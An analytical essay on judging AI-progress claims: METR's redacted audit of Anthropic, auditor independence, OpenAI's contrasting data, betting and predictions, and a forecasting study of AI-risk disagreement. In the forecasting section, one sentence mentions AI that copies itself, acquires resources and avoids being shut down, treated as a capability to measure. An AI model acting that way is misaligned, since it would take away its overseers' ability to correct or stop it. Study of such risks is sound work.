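METR's report of 5 November provoked an argument about whether outsiders should have believed the labs sooner. Mowshowitz wrote that people with inside information had long been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, and asked why anyone was surprised when auditors who saw that information reached a similar conclusion. He thought that anyone who changed their views a lot was probably right to do so, but must have made a mistake earlier. He changed his own views only slightly. He also pointed out that six weeks before METR's report,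 Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up with its Opus 5.5 model.

If an outsider is confident that some hidden evidence would raise their probability, they should raise it now rather than wait to see the evidence.

That confidence was hard to justify for most of the past two years, though. Anthropic first predicted in March 2025 that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, but the acceleration METR measured began only after October 2025. The labs were predicting a speed-up that had not yet begun, and they might have predicted it in any case, so an outsider who discounted the early forecast was not ignoring private evidence of one.

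Staff reports of higher productivity also had a poor record. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it made them 19% slower. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but it was a good reason to distrust engineers who said they felt faster. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it cited its earlier research on this problem as one reason to give the company's staff survey little weight.

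By September 2026, Amodei was describing a recent change, which he dated to about the summer, and his company had quantified it. Lying about a recent change is easier to detect than lying in a forecast, and he made this claim shortly before outsiders finished examining the records. So Mowshowitz's criticism is fair for those last two months, but much less fair for the preceding year and a half.

### Auditors who can't show their evidence

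An independent evaluator can make a lab's claims more credible without making the lab's secrets public, because outsiders are less likely to hear a false claim if an evaluator has checked it. Four METR researchers who spend 11 weeks with a company's data are likely to notice if its account is badly wrong, and they have less to gain than the company does from repeating it.

Under the terms of the Anthropic study, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not check their abilities directly.

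Outsiders who can read only the redacted report have to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't follow the argument for themselves. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much". The redactions don't show that Anthropic hid the evidence because it was weak, though. METR was free to state its conclusions, so Anthropic could not have used redactions to turn an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one.

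METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from the labs, but it needs their permission to get access. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and says that its updated policy would require the person to step aside. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR and Anthropic are therefore less independent of each other than a bank and its examiner, the comparison Anthropic uses, though none of this suggests that the finding is wrong.

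The best check would be an analysis by a second group with separate data. OpenAI published its own analysis in November, with more detail than METR had been able to release. On a measure similar to the one behind METR's headline figure, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, although its staff found AI very useful and many of them used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI may simply have differed that year. But OpenAI's analysis should have made readers less confident that METR's result applied to frontier AI in general and not just to Anthropic.

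Mowshowitz supports the more forceful remedy of having the US Congress subpoena the unredacted report. Legislators could then question the people involved, and a company could not end the arrangement if it disliked the result. Most of the public would still have to rely on other people's accounts of the report.

### Predictions and bets

Experts can make an outsider's job easier by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Once they agree on a definition of AGI, they need to make dated predictions on which their theories differ and which can be checked well before AGI arrives.

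Toner and colleagues suggest dividing AI research into successive stages, from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting a research strategy. The time AI takes to move from one stage to the next gives some indication of when it will reach the last. They also list information that labs could disclose, which can be turned into opposing predictions.

| What a lab could report | If AI research is about to take off | If bottlenecks will hold it back |
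|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments that AI designed | Its share grows quickly | Its share stays small |
| Hiring | Demand falls for scientists as well as engineers | Demand falls for junior engineers but not for scientists |
| Work left for people | It shrinks | New kinds of work keep appearing |
| Best internal model compared with best public one | The gap widens | The gap stays about the same |

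None of these signs is decisive. A lab might keep a model private because of a security problem, and hiring could lag behind a very fast takeoff. But these signs are still more useful than another benchmark on which everyone expects AI to improve.

Bets penalize experts who exaggerate their forecasts. Suppose a believer gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a sceptic gives it 20%. They are offered a bet in which the sceptic pays the believer $60 if it arrives by then, and the believer pays the sceptic $40 if it doesn't. By their own probabilities, the believer expects to gain 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20 and the sceptic expects to gain 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 = $20, so both should accept. If one of them refuses, an outsider might suspect that the stated probability was exaggerated.

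Refusing a bet on AGI is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. The believer would collect the winnings in a world with AGI, where money might be worth much less to them because everything is cheap or civilisation is in trouble. If they think a dollar in that world would be worth only a quarter as much to them, the expected result changes from a gain of $20 to a loss of $7, and they should refuse even though they sincerely believe the 60% estimate.

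Paying the believer first avoids part of this problem. The sceptic could pay $100 now, and the believer would repay $200 at the start of 2029 if AGI hadn't arrived. The believer expects to repay $80 on average, and the sceptic expects to receive $160. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to pay, and someone who expects the world to change completely in two years may not save for the bill. They also have to agree on who decides whether AGI has arrived. Small stakes mean little to people whose reputations or shares are worth far more. An employee who bets with knowledge of unreleased models may also be breaking their employer's rules.

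Bets on nearer events avoid most of these difficulties. A bet on METR's next time horizon estimate pays out in ordinary money, and a published number settles it. But winning it would be only weak evidence about AGI.

### When sceptics and worried experts talked

Structured debate might help if people disagree because they have heard different arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study followed a 2022 tournament in which experts and general forecasters gave very different estimates of major risks to humanity.

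In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group, which consisted of specialists, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, which consisted mainly of superforecasters. Participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

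Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Likelihood ratios make this less surprising. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the concerned group were right as if it were wrong, and few single events provide evidence that strong.

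The groups were much closer on a question that covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The broader definition explains some of that agreement, but the answers also suggest that many of the sceptics thought AI could eventually be very dangerous and differed from the concerned group mainly about how soon. The study is therefore relevant to timelines, although its questions were about risk.

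The participants still disagreed after weeks of exchanging information, so a lack of information was probably not their main problem. They may have interpreted the same arguments differently because they started with different assumptions about how quickly the world can change. The study was small and took place three years before the events of 2026, so it can't show how the same people would react now. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), by the study's lead author, presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters as a group have since moved their dates for AGI decades earlier, so events may persuade people even when discussion does not.

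New evidence may not settle the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues warn that new data on AI research could fit both the theory that it will take off and the theory that it will level off. In one version of the second theory, AI also automates more and more of the work, but each improvement leads to a smaller one. For a while, this would look the same from outside as a takeoff. If both theories had made it 90% likely that a lab would report AI writing 95% of its code, the report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about which theory is right. The observations that would distinguish the theories concern the highest levels of automation, and Toner and colleagues expect there may be little data on those until shortly before AI research is fully automated.
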